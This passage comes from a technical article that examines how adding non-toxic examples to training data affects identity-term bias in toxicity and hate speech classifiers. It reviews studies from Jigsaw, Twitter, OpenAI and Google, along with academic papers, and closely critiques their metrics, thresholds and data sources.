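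A term can also cause false positives without being imbalanced itself. Conversation AI's training code starts from GloVe embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. If the network learns to associate the numbers for "gay" with toxicity, it may associate "bisexual" with toxicity too. This would show up in scores on template sentences but not in counts of comments containing "bisexual", so both are worth checking before leaving a term out.

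Some researchers have treated all identity terms as one group, which makes rare terms easy to overlook. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) built a training set from forum comments released by Jigsaw, with 50,000 comments in each of four categories: toxic or harmless, with or without a reference to any identity. They then tested their best model on 1,984 tweets by members of the US House of Representatives that mentioned an identity, assuming that none was toxic. The model flagged 6.9% of them, while Perspective flagged 10.3%.

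But their model also flagged 78 tweets that Perspective had not, including good wishes for Ramadan and a message for Transgender Day of Visibility. Most of these tweets were positive and mentioned identities that were less common in the training data. References to women and to race dominated the identity category, so the category as a whole could be balanced while terms for religion and sexuality were not. Reichert and colleagues had written templates with a wide range of terms and used software to paraphrase them, but concluded that the paraphrases offered too few different positive contexts. A rare term may therefore need more varied examples than paraphrasing provides, even if it has the right number of them.

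#### Words with several senses

A simple count of comments containing a word such as "black" mixes references to people with references to colours. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of the 976 harmless comments containing "black" are about cats, cars or ink, and that all 147 toxic ones are about people. The toxic rate for the word in its ethnic sense would then be 28% instead of 13.1%, and the number of harmless comments to add would rise from about 410 to about 1,010.

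The added texts can also contain a term without referring to the group. A thousand passages about black holes and black-and-white films would meet the quota for "black" but give the model hardly any examples of harmless statements about Black people. "Straight", "blind" and "old", all on the 2018 list, have similar problems. The most direct solution is to have people mark which comments refer to a group, as Jigsaw later did for its forum comments, and count those comments instead of word matches. However, the method is attractive partly because it needs no new human labels, and this solution would require them.

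#### Texts with several terms

A passage about gay rights may also contain "homosexual" and "lesbian", so adding it can reduce three deficits. A developer who calculates every deficit at the start and then fills them one by one will add too many examples.

In the full dataset, for example, "homosexual" needs about 520 more harmless comments. If 300 of the 4,320 texts added for "gay" also contain "homosexual", only about 220 more are needed. If 1,000 of them do, the toxic rate for "homosexual" drops to about 6%, well below the overall rate, and more harmless texts can only lower it further. Recounting after each batch makes sense, as does preferring texts with a single listed term once the related terms are close to their targets. Dixon and colleagues do not say how they handled such overlaps.

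Balancing each term separately can also leave combinations of terms unbalanced. Comments with "black" and comments with "lesbian" could each have a toxic rate of 9.6% even if most comments with both words were insults. The 51 terms form 1,275 possible pairs, and most will be too rare for a meaningful count.

### Why only non-toxic examples

A developer could also reach the same toxic rate by deleting toxic comments, but for "gay" this would mean keeping only 39 of the 498 and losing most of the dataset's examples of the word used as an insult. Another option is to change how much each comment counts in training, which produces the same balance without adding or deleting any.

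Adding harmless texts directly targets false positives and keeps every example of abuse in the training data. It also takes little work, because a developer can take text from a source that is almost free of abuse and assume it is non-toxic, whereas people would have to find and check toxic examples.

Adding non-toxic examples can only help terms that appear in toxic comments too often. If an unusually small share of the comments containing a term are toxic, a model may score insults containing it too low, and more harmless examples would make this worse. Perspective's first model had a mild problem of this kind with "straight". Reaching the target for such a term would require adding Np/(1 − p) − T toxic examples.

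Reichert and colleagues changed the number of comments in one of their four categories at a time, in steps of 10,000. Adding toxic comments raised false positives and lowered false negatives, because the model became more likely to label any comment toxic. When the added toxic comments mentioned an identity, the gap between the false positive rates for comments with and without identities closed at 10,000 comments, then opened again. So it is possible to add too many examples, at least toxic ones.

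They reduced the number of harmless comments in steps, from the original number down to 50,000, so they did not test adding comments. Removing harmless comments that mentioned an identity slightly widened the gap in false positive rates, as one would expect if adding such comments narrows it.

The overall toxic rate matters too, as the fully rebalanced training set shows. Half of that set was toxic, compared with 8% of the original comments. The best model's false positive rate rose from 3% to 11% on comments that mentioned an identity and from 1% to 6% on the others. The researchers concluded that bias had decreased because the ratio between the two rates fell from 3 to about 1.8. But the gap between them grew from 2 to 5 percentage points, and the model flagged many more harmless comments about identity groups.

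### A test of length matching on misogynous tweets

Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, compared supplementation with and without length matching. They used a public dataset of 4,000 training tweets and 1,000 test tweets, with about 45% of each set misogynous. Their classifier used a ready-made sentence encoder to turn each tweet into a list of numbers, which it passed to a small neural network. It reached 72% accuracy, two percentage points more than the winner of the competition for which the dataset was made.

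The identity terms were synonyms of "woman" from a thesaurus, along with their plurals. Nozza and colleagues dropped terms that appeared fewer than three times, because a model's output for a word absent from its training data depends on other factors, such as the sentence encoder. They put the remaining twelve terms into templates such as "___ should be protected" and "___ should be killed", which gave 1,464 sentences, half of them misogynous.

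They then trained four more versions of the classifier. For the balanced version, they added tweets from another hate speech dataset until the share of misogynous tweets for the most imbalanced terms matched that of the whole training set. At a target of 45%, about 1.2 harmless tweets offset each misogynous one, compared with 9.4 in the Wikipedia data. For the length-balanced version, they did the same within ranges of tweet length. The other two versions were random controls, one for each balanced version, with the same number of added tweets. The researchers repeated the sampling ten times and trained ten models on each sample.

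| Version | AUC, test tweets | AUC, templates | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no additions | 0.717 | 0.634 | 17.49 | 20.64 |
| Balanced | 0.705 | 0.642 | 9.61 | 18.65 |
| Random control | 0.713 | 0.640 | 11.44 | 26.28 |
| Balanced by length | 0.700 | 0.644 | 8.80 | 12.42 |
| Random control by length | 0.714 | 0.638 | 12.18 | 26.90 |

As in the Wikipedia study, the equality differences are too large to come from a single model, so they are probably sums over ten training runs. If so, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points in the reference model to about 7 in the length-balanced one. The same gap for false negative rates fell from about 17 points to about 10.

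Length matching lowered FNED, the false negative measure, from 18.65 to 12.42, but FPED, the false positive measure, only from 9.61 to 8.80. The paper does not explain why FNED fell more. The length of the added tweets cannot be the whole reason, because the length-matched random control did no better than the ordinary one. Tweets are short, which leaves less room for a length imbalance than among talk page comments, so length matching may matter more for longer texts.

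AUC on the test tweets fell from 0.717 to 0.700 with length matching, compared with a drop of 0.001 in the Wikipedia experiment. AUC on the templates rose by only 0.010.

#### Why random tweets helped

The random control reduced FPED about three quarters as much as the balanced version did. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, random snippets slightly increased FPED. In a Conversation AI (2018) demonstration with three runs of each Wikipedia model, random snippets also increased the spread in pinned AUC from 0.036 to 0.076 on a squared scale, while targeted snippets more than halved it.

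The most likely explanation is that the two studies set the classification threshold differently. Adding non-toxic examples lowers a model's toxicity scores in general, whatever words the examples contain. Dixon and colleagues chose a new threshold for each model, which largely cancels this drop. Nozza and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 for every model, so the drop reduced false positives.

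Adding non-toxic examples can also reduce FPED without making the model treat the terms more equally. Suppose a model flags 60% of harmless sentences with one term and 20% of those with another. The overall rate is 40%, and FPED is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the added examples lower the model's scores enough to halve both rates, to 30% and 10%, FPED drops to 0.2, but the model still flags one term three times as often as the other.

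The amount of added data probably mattered as well. The Wikipedia snippets hardly changed the overall toxic rate, but the misogyny dataset was much smaller and almost half misogynous, so additions could shift the balance further. The paper gives no count of the added tweets. The random tweets were also closer in style to the training data than encyclopedia articles are to talk page comments. They came from a dataset about sexism and racism, so a fair number may have mentioned women, which would have made the control a weaker version of the treatment.

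#### Why the model missed more misogyny

Nozza and colleagues report that the mitigated models had higher false negative rates, with large differences between runs. They attribute this to adding only non-misogynous examples. They nevertheless conclude that mitigation reduced both kinds of error for each term, which does not match the results they describe. Mitigation did reduce FNED, the variation in false negative rates between terms. The length-balanced model missed more misogynous sentences, but its misses were spread more evenly across the twelve terms.

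Both random controls increased FNED, which a general fall in scores could also explain. If sentences with the words most closely tied to misogyny still score higher, sentences with the other words drop below the threshold first, and the gap in false negative rates between terms widens. Targeted additions especially lower the scores of the strongly linked words, so false negative rates become more even across terms.

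A later retest makes the rise in missed misogyny look serious. Attanasio and colleagues ran the reference model and a debiased version on the same templates and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged sentences that are misogynous with the share of misogynous sentences that the model catches. For the misogynous class, F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.29. The average F1 over both classes fell much less, from 0.50 to 0.45. Because exactly half of the sentences are misogynous, we can estimate from these scores that the reference model flagged about 53% of the misogynous sentences and the same share of the harmless ones. The debiased model flagged about 20% of each.

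In the retest, the additions mostly made the classifier flag fewer sentences and did little to help it tell toxic from non-toxic ones. The average subgroup AUC was 0.50 both before and after the additions, no better than guessing. Nozza and colleagues found a higher AUC on the templates, and neither paper explains the difference, but mitigation barely changed the AUC in either.

#### Why the summary score barely moved

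Nozza and colleagues also calculated a weighted bias score, which combines overall AUC with the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs of all the terms. A higher score is better. One version uses ordinary averages over the terms, and the other uses a power mean that gives much more weight to the terms with the lowest AUCs.

| Version | Score with power mean | Score with ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, no additions | 0.594 | 0.641 |
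| Balanced | 0.593 | 0.654 |
| Random control | 0.591 | 0.646 |
| Balanced by length | 0.595 | 0.652 |
| Random control by length | 0.586 | 0.644 |

The researchers write that the debiased models did better than all the others. But when measured by the power mean, the balanced model scored slightly below the reference, and the length-balanced model scored only 0.001 above it.

FPED halved while this score hardly changed because AUC depends only on the order of the model's scores. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged but can sharply reduce the number of sentences above the fixed threshold that FPED uses. In a comparison of each model's best results, BPSN AUC did rise slightly for nine of the twelve terms, but the power mean depends mostly on the terms with the lowest values, so gains elsewhere barely affect it.

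Choosing a new threshold for each version, as Dixon and colleagues did, would separate the two effects. If FPED then stayed close to 8.80 for the length-balanced model and returned to about 17 for the random controls, the improvement would be due to the terms and lengths of the added tweets. The published figures include error rates at only one threshold, so they can't separate the effects.

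## Where the added examples come from

A developer who has worked out that the training data needs a few thousand more non-toxic texts containing "gay" must then find them and have a reason to label them non-toxic. Developers have taken such texts from encyclopedia articles, datasets labelled by other researchers, paraphrases of a few handwritten sentences and, more recently, language models.

### Wikipedia articles

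Dixon and colleagues took their 4,620 snippets from Wikipedia articles and assumed that published article text is non-toxic. To check this, they labelled 1,000 texts and found that 99.5% were non-toxic. At that rate, about 23 of the added snippets would be toxic, too few to harm the classifier much.

They turned to articles because they thought that collecting more harmless comments "could be prohibitively expensive or impossible". That looks too pessimistic for Wikipedia. About 0.26% of the harmless comments in the labelled dataset contain "gay", and the talk pages held 63 million comments, so there may be some 160,000 harmless ones that a keyword search would find. If nine in ten of the results were harmless, as the earlier estimate for a random sample suggests, raters would have to check fewer than 4,000 comments to get the 3,460 needed for "gay". Twitter later did something similar, using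 keywords to find tweets for people to label. Articles are still cheaper because nobody has to label them, and a small website may not have enough comments of its own to search.

The drawback is that articles, which Dixon and colleagues call a "slightly different domain", don't read like comments. The model can therefore learn to treat article-like writing as a sign that text is non-toxic. The table uses the estimates for "gay" from the previous section.

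| Training texts containing "gay" | Toxic | Non-toxic | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk page comments | 398 | 296 | 57% |
| Added article snippets | about 0 | 3,460 | about 0% |
| Together | 398 | 3,756 | 9.6% |

The word "gay" no longer predicts toxicity across the whole training set, but it still predicts toxicity just as well among the comments. A network that recognises article prose by its dates, third person and lack of "you" can score every snippet correctly from style alone and still treat "gay" as a sign of abuse in comments. That doesn't help someone who writes "I am a gay man" in a discussion. Unbalanced lengths cause the same kind of problem, but length is much easier for a developer to measure than style.

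The model did not rely on this shortcut completely, since adding the targeted snippets lowered FPED on the template sentences by 29%. Those sentences, such as "I am a gay person, ask me anything", look nothing like an encyclopedia, so a model that had learned only about style would have scored them much as before. The random snippets had the same encyclopedic style but did not lower FPED at all, so the model must have learned something from the words in the targeted snippets.

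But 71% of the original FPED remained, and a partial shortcut is one possible reason. The templates are also an easy test, because a sentence of six or eight words contains far fewer signs of style than a long comment and gives the model little to use except the identity term. The shortcut would therefore fit Jigsaw's later finding that its mitigation helped short comments much more than long ones, although most of the examples Jigsaw added were short, which could also explain the difference.

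To settle the question, researchers could train one model with article snippets and another with the same number of harmless talk page comments, matched by term and length. They could then test both models on real harmless texts containing the terms, drawn from articles and discussions. If the first model improved mainly on the article texts, it would have learned the style of articles. Testing it on hateful claims written in a dry, scholarly tone would show whether it had also become too likely to classify such prose as non-toxic. Dixon and colleagues did not run this comparison.

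Language models could now write much of the test material. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) used them to write test cases for hate speech classifiers, because the sentences in an existing test suite, built from templates, were generic and unlike real posts. The new cases exposed weaknesses that the older suite missed.

Words with several senses, such as "black", are a problem in Wikipedia searches too. Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, built a tool that could help, with a lexicon of 15,123 identity terms and filters meant to separate references to people from other uses. When they tested it on forum comments, the filters missed so many references to people that simple word matching had a higher F1. Such misses are a serious flaw when measuring a dataset, but they matter less when collecting snippets. Wikipedia has far more text than a developer needs, so losing good passages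 is acceptable as long as the ones that remain are about people.

### Datasets that others have labelled

Harmless texts can come from an existing dataset of social media posts, which are more suitable in style and already labeled by people. Nozza and colleagues took their extra tweets from such a dataset.

The raters may have answered a different question. In a hate speech dataset, "not hateful" can cover ordinary insults and condescension. *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Casula and Tonelli, 2024) gives the example of a post, labeled non-hateful, that dismisses something as a joke because no black girls dream of such things. A rater asked whether the post was rude or disrespectful might well say yes, in which case a developer who added it as a harmless use of "black" would be giving a toxicity classifier a wrong label.

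A classifier that does well on one of these datasets often does badly on another. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on four hate speech benchmarks. Its F1 score ranged from 55.5% to 85.3%, and that of a classifier built for tweets ranged from 68.8% to 90.8%. The benchmarks differ in definitions, topics and platforms, so we can't tell from these figures which difference matters most.

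Public datasets also tend to have few examples for the groups that most need them. In HateXplain, the three most frequent target groups account for 44.4% of the labelled posts, and the ten least frequent together account for 2.7%.

OpenAI ran into several of these problems when it built its moderation model, as Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's own traffic, where texts were usually much longer. One version gave high hate scores to anything containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples were short tweets. Another flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants", which appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful. Adding only harmless tweets could cause the opposite error by teaching the model to treat "#" as a sign that a text is safe.

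### Paraphrases of a few sentences

Reichert and colleagues added reworded template comments to their training set. Their software changed "I am black and I feel that this issue is important to me" to "I'm black and I think this problem is significant to me".

A faithful paraphrase of a harmless sentence is also harmless, so it needs no new labeling, but it describes the same situation. In both sentences, a speaker names an identity and then calls something important, and a thousand more like them would not include a holiday greeting or a news report. Reichert and colleagues attributed their model's remaining errors to this lack of variety and to the rarity of some terms.

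The experiment doesn't test the researchers' diagnosis, though it is plausible. The original data already had more than 192,000 harmless comments that mentioned an identity, and the rebalanced set used only 50,000, so the paraphrases weren't needed to fill a shortage. The researchers also don't report results for a rebalanced model without paraphrases. The paraphrasing software dates from 2017, so a current language model would probably reword the same sentences more freely.

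### Text written by language models

Language models can invent new situations as well as new wordings. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), an early large project, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. About half were benign, with at least 10,000 for each group.

ToxiGen collected benign sentences about each group from blogs and news articles, then gave GPT-3 a few at a time to generate a similar one. The best results were added to the collection until there were 20 to 50 example sentences per group. The generated statements average about 90 characters, so they would fall in the bucket for short comments, where harmless examples are probably scarcest.

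The researchers produced a smaller part of the dataset with a method designed to find a classifier's mistakes. As GPT-3 generated a benign sentence, the method chose words by giving equal weight to their probability under GPT-3 and the toxicity score an existing classifier gave the sentence so far. This favors harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. Those are the most useful for training, because a harmless text that already has a low toxicity score hardly changes the model.

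*ToxiGen* labels a sentence as benign if the examples in its prompt were benign. In a check of 63 prompts, human raters agreed with that label for 95.2% of the sentences written without the classifier and 92.1% of those written with it, compared with 99.5% for Wikipedia. Among the 3,460 additions for "gay", Wikipedia's error rate of 0.5% would give about 17 wrong labels, and *ToxiGen*'s lower rate of 4.8% would give about 166. The training set has only about 398 toxic comments with the word, so 166 doubtful or toxic texts labelled as harmless would be a substantial number by comparison.

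Fine-tuning on *ToxiGen* improved existing classifiers. On three datasets of human-written posts, the AUC of HateBERT, a language model adapted to abusive text, rose from 0.60 to 0.71, 0.60 to 0.67 and 0.47 to 0.66. Because the training data included both toxic and benign statements, the gains can't be credited to the benign ones. AUC also doesn't measure how many harmless mentions of each group the classifiers still flagged.

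#### Filtering with a biased judge

Developers now often use a second model to check the examples a first model generates, but this can remove the examples that would reduce bias. Casula and Tonelli started with 1,000 real posts and added about 30,000 synthetic ones, including non-hateful posts about particular groups that they hoped would counter identity-term bias. They kept a synthetic post only if a classifier trained on the same 1,000 real posts assigned it the intended label. If that classifier had learned to associate "gay" with hate, it would reject the harmless posts containing the word that were needed to correct this association.

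Adding the augmented data to training improved F1 by more than 10% for hate speech about origin, religion and disability. Simple augmentation methods often did better than the language models, and combining the two tended to work best. F1 depends on both false positives and false negatives, so these gains do not show how much false positives fell.

Larger judges have the same weakness. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, asked GPT-5-mini to label 7,838 machine-written texts that already had human labels. Based on their counts, the model labeled about 18% of the harmless texts hateful and about 7% of the hateful ones harmless. It did worst on texts about Asian, Black and non-binary people. A developer who used it as a filter would lose many harmless texts about these groups, probably including those most useful for reducing a classifier's bias.

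*PersonaHate* used eight language models to write short monologues in the voices of 2,285 invented characters, each giving positive or negative views of 34 groups. A text counts as hateful if at least four of six judges label it hateful. From 791,283 texts, the researchers drew a balanced training set of 33,726 hateful and 33,726 non-hateful examples. The labels matched the majority of human raters in 87% of 400 cases.

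The panel's published accuracy, precision and recall on HateXplain imply that it flagged about a quarter of the harmless posts. *PersonaHate* contains 681,495 non-hateful texts, but only 621,520 prompts asked for positive views, so at least 59,975 of those texts must be answers to prompts that asked for a character's negative opinions. Many of these answers might count as toxic under the broader definition that Dixon and colleagues used.

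The project offers good evidence that variety matters. With 10,000 training texts in every case, a classifier trained on five groups and one language model reached an average F1 of 72.4% on four outside benchmarks. Using all 34 groups raised this to 74.7%, and using eight language models with the original five groups raised it to 76.4%. A developer who needs a thousand harmless texts about one group may therefore get better results by generating a few hundred with each of several models.

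#### Guard models

Guard models are classifiers that check what people ask a language model and what it answers. They have the same problem with identity terms, and their developers have tried to correct it with synthetic data.

Markov and colleagues added 69,000 examples to OpenAI's training data, using templates such as "[subject] is selfish". A sentence was hateful if its subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object such as a "black blanket". The contrast was meant to teach the model that neither the group's name nor the unkind adjective is hateful by itself. However, the safe sentences are about objects, so they include no harmless statements about people.

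On real traffic, the additions raised the model's area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure is high when a model finds most of the rare hateful texts without flagging many others, and 1 is perfect. Adding 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic then raised it to 0.843. Those samples included hateful texts too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, but it suggests that text from the right domain helps a lot. Markov and colleagues give no false positive rates for individual terms, and they acknowledge that the model might still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay".

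*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google trained its guard model mainly on synthetic data. The team generated 120,000 examples, added 14,000 from an existing dataset and selected 15,000 for three human raters to label, of which 10,500 were for training. The team then made more examples by swapping identity terms in existing sentences, and human auditors removed bad results.

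The selection step may have worked against fairness. It favoured texts that an earlier model scored near 0.5, where its predictions were least certain. A harmless sentence that the model classified as hateful with high confidence would score far from 0.5, and the team kept only 10% of high-confidence examples to catch such mistakes. The report doesn't compare the finished model with one trained without the swapped sentences, so their effect on false positives is unknown.

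The projects above leave the main question open because none of them trained a classifier with and without machine-written harmless mentions, added the same number of unrelated texts as a control, and compared false positives for each group. Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026), in *ToxiGAN*, had a language model write neutral texts, but used them as reference points for generating toxic examples.

A training method meant to reduce bias may not reduce it. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) compared several classifiers on sentences that differed mainly in the group they mentioned. ToxDect-roberta had the largest bias, even though it was trained specifically to mitigate bias. Its predictions shifted towards hate by as much as 33.9% when a sentence mentioned black people.

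### How much synthetic text is too much

Synthetic text is so easy to generate that a developer could add far more than the formula requires. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026), a study of chat messages from the online game World of Tanks, contains the most precise warning against this. Pulipaka first had a language model write new messages, but they were too generic to pass for the short, slangy originals, so he had it paraphrase real ones instead.

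The classifier did best when paraphrases made up 5% of the training data. Its F1, averaged over six classes of message, was 0.623, compared with 0.597 without synthetic data. At 10% it fell to 0.585, and the other proportions tested between 2% and 15% also scored below 0.597.

The narrow peak at 5% may be partly luck. Only three of the 5,375 test messages were extremist, but that class counted for a sixth of the score. If the final system had missed one of the three, its average score would have dropped by about 0.03, more than the whole gain from the synthetic data. The scores also vary irregularly with the amount of synthetic data, rather than rising steadily to 5% and then falling.

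More importantly for identity-term bias, all the paraphrases were of toxic messages. They made the classifier more likely to predict toxic classes, whereas harmless mentions of identity groups should have the opposite effect. The 5% figure therefore can't be applied to such mentions.

Other projects, also working on different tasks, have found upper limits on how much synthetic data is useful. Markov and colleagues found that unchecked synthetic data hurt OpenAI's model when there was twice as much of it as labelled data. *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs* (2024), which tried to make a language model itself less biased, used 500 synthetic examples because 200 had little effect and 1,000 damaged the model's language ability.

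The added examples' share of the whole dataset is a poor measure of their influence on the model. The Wikipedia snippets made up only 3.5% of the enlarged training set but, by the estimate above, five in six of the texts containing "gay". Any fault in the snippets, such as a wrong label or a recognizable style, would be hard to notice in the dataset as a whole but would dominate what the model learned about that word. Dixon and colleagues tested only one amount of added data, so their results can't show at what point the benefit would level off or turn into harm.

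## The test on Twitter's abuse model

A platform with its own posts and annotators can add examples that match the style of its training data. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) tested this at Twitter in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, adding newly labelled tweets to the training data of a production model. Differences between keywords shrank only slightly, and the additions improved results for some keywords and worsened them for others.

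### What the model did

The model scored tweets for "marginal abuse", such as insults and malicious cursing that did not break Twitter's rules. These tweets stayed online, but Twitter tried not to recommend them. Twitter sometimes added tweets to a user's home timeline from accounts the user did not follow, but it excluded tweets that scored above a threshold. It also used the scores to help rank replies and decide when to ask users to reconsider a tweet before posting it.

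A false positive therefore reduced the tweet's reach. The author's followers could still see it, but fewer strangers did, and the author could miss out on new followers.

Twitter, now X, still filters its recommendations. The code it published in August 2026 for its "For You" feed includes filters that decide whether strangers see a post, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

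### How the model influenced its own training data

Twitter chose tweets for training in two ways. One sample was random but weighted toward tweets with more views. The other consisted of tweets that the current model scored highly or that users were likely to report. Five annotators judged each tweet, and the majority decided its label.

| Sample | Abusive | Non-abusive | Toxic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
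| High score or likely to be reported | 39,018 | 89,050 | 30.5% |
| Random, weighted by views | 8,175 | 378,415 | 2.1% |
| Total | 47,193 | 467,465 | 9.2% |

The high-scoring sample made up a quarter of the data but contained 83% of the abusive examples. It also created a feedback loop, because the current model's scores influenced the next model's training data.

Suppose a word appears in 10,000 tweets, of which 1,000 are abusive. The model gives high scores to 800 of the abusive tweets and 1,800 of the harmless ones. If Twitter samples only from these 2,600 tweets, about 31% of the examples with the word will be abusive, compared with 10% of all tweets containing it. The next model may then link the word with abuse more strongly, which would affect the next sample.

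The loop partly corrects itself. People label the tweets, so the 1,800 harmless tweets enter the training data as harmless, and these are the most useful ones for training the model. But the other 7,200 can enter only through the random sample. Yee and colleagues did not measure how much the loop contributed to the bias.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses loops in which a model labels some of its own future training data, so its mistakes become labels. At Twitter, by contrast, the model affected only which tweets people labelled. The selection of tweets can still matter, because *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) lists over-sampling of abuse as a possible cause of false positives.

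### Finding keywords in the model's errors

Yee and colleagues searched for words that were common in the model's false positives, rather than writing a list by hand. They used labelled tweets from April to August 2021 and an earlier version of the model.

They first represented each tweet as a list of tf-idf values, one per word. In its simplest form, the value is

tf-idf = (occurrences in the tweet) × log(number of tweets / number of tweets with the word),

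so a rare word counts for more than a common one. They dropped standard filler words, along with words that appeared in more than 5% of tweets or fewer than 0.02%, which left 6,313. They then trained a linear model to predict whether a tweet was a false positive. A linear model gives each word a weight and adds up the weighted values, so a large positive weight marks a word that often appears in false positives. The researchers read through the 350 words with the largest weights and sorted them into groups.

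Sixteen identity terms from Jigsaw's list were among them, including "gay", "Muslim" and "deaf". The search also found words that the list lacked:

- More identity terms, such as "Islam", "woman" and "girl".
- Slurs that their targets have reclaimed, as in the "slut walks" against stigma.
- Words common in counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge abuse, such as "racist" and "privileged".
- Names of countries and regions, such as Palestine, Ethiopia and China.
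- Swear words that serve as intensifiers or as part of the grammar. In African-American English, "I saw his ass at the store yesterday" just means that the speaker saw him.

Many political and sexual terms also had large weights, but the researchers left those for future work.

The ranking can understate the problem for words that appear mostly in abusive tweets, because the linear model was trained to distinguish false positives from all other tweets, including abusive ones. Suppose one word appears in 900 harmless and 100 abusive tweets, and the abuse model wrongly flags 90 of the harmless ones. Another word appears in 100 harmless and 900 abusive tweets, and the abuse model wrongly flags 50 of the harmless ones. False positives make up 9% of the tweets with the first word and 5% of those with the second, so the first word would tend to rank higher, even though the abuse model flags only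 a tenth of the harmless tweets with that word and half of those with the second. Training the linear model on harmless tweets alone would avoid this.

The search also depends on how annotators label the tweets. If they label a friendly use of a reclaimed slur as abusive, the tweet does not count as a false positive. And the frequency cutoff removes words that only small communities use.

A word can also get a large weight because it appears alongside other words that cause the model's errors. Hartmann and colleagues tested the effect of individual words more directly in their audit of five commercial services, by masking words and measuring how the scores changed. For four of the services, "gay" was among the five words that contributed most to false positives on at least one dataset. The method took more than a million queries, whereas a linear model needs only the existing labels and scores.

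Other systems also seem to react to swear words. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming site Twitch's AutoMod tool, found profanity in nearly 73% of the tool's false positives on one dataset. But that dataset contains a lot of profanity, so the figure alone does not show that swear words caused the errors.

No list of words can cover every false positive. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on harmless comments. About half of the comments it wrongly called toxic contained no offensive term. In further tests on several language models, adding a phrase that set the topic changed the false positive rate, so a comment's topic can matter as well as its wording.

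### The added tweets

For each keyword they chose to correct, Yee and colleagues added random tweets containing it, half as many as the non-abusive examples with that keyword in the original training data. In total they added about 46,000 tweets, which enlarged the original set of 514,658 by 9%.

Unlike the Wikipedia snippets, some of the added tweets were abusive. Annotators labelled 7,987 tweets abusive and 36,039 non-abusive, a toxic rate of about 18%. That is twice the rate in the original data, so adding the tweets slightly raised the overall rate.

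The two counts in the published table of dataset sizes sum to 44,026, but the table gives their total as 46,414. The total for the enlarged training set also includes the extra 2,388 tweets. The researchers do not explain the difference, but it is too small to matter overall.

### The results

The researchers compared the original and supplemented models on tweets from February to May 2022, using 33 keywords. Their main measure was BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless tweets with a keyword tend to get higher abuse scores than abusive tweets without it. They summarised the differences between keywords by the gap between the best and worst keyword scores and by the spread across all keywords. They measured overall performance on a separate random sample of 21,686 tweets, of which 916 were abusive.

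| Measure | Original | Supplemented |
|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC, gap | 0.317 | 0.264 |
| BPSN AUC, spread | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Subgroup AUC, gap | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Subgroup AUC, spread | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| BNSP AUC, gap | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| BNSP AUC, spread | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Precision–recall AUC, all tweets | 0.657 | 0.645 |
| Ordinary AUC, all tweets | 0.963 | 0.961 |

All six measures of disparity improved, and both measures of overall performance got slightly worse. Yee and colleagues concluded that the supplemented model was better, but called the fairness improvements minimal.

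The gap in BPSN AUC fell by 17%, but it depends on only two keywords and would also shrink if the best keyword got worse. The spread across all the keywords fell by less than 2%, so the added examples did little to make false positives more even across them.

The paper labels the spread "var", for variance, but defines it as a standard deviation. The figure of 0.063 has to be a standard deviation, because if all the keywords lie within a range of 0.317, their variance cannot be much more than 0.025.

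Both summary measures come from Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, another Twitter paper. Its main point is that chance alone makes groups look different. If a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, and each group has 50 test texts, the measured accuracies will still have a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. The paper therefore estimates the real variance as

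variance between groups = observed variance − average sampling variance.

The spread in the table includes this kind of correction, but the gap does not, and small groups inflate it. Ordinary methods also give misleading confidence intervals for summaries like these. Lum and colleagues solved this problem for error rates but not for AUC, so Yee and colleagues gave no intervals for the gaps and spreads. A change from 0.063 to 0.062 could easily be noise.

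The drop in overall performance is also uncertain. Precision–recall AUC fell by 0.012, while each model's score had a standard deviation of 0.017 when the researchers resampled the test tweets. Both models scored the same tweets, so comparing them directly on each resample would show the difference more clearly, but the paper reports only separate figures for each model.

The experiment also had no random control. The original training data ended in September 2021, but the added tweets came from February 1, 2022, the day before the test period began. Newer tweets might improve a model whatever words they contain, so even the small gains may not be due to the keywords.

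### Why the effect varied between keywords

BPSN AUC rose for some keywords and fell for others. Yee and colleagues sorted the keywords into eight themes, but the results were just as inconsistent. For example, BPSN AUC improved for gender terms as a group but not for potentially insulting words for women.

They then checked whether the changes correlated with properties of the data, including the number of examples from each sample, the share that were abusive and the growth in examples for each keyword. None of the correlations had a p-value below 0.1. With 33 keywords, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to meet that threshold, so these checks could have missed a real but modest relationship.

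The explanations below are conjectures. The published results cannot confirm any of them.

#### The flat 50% rule

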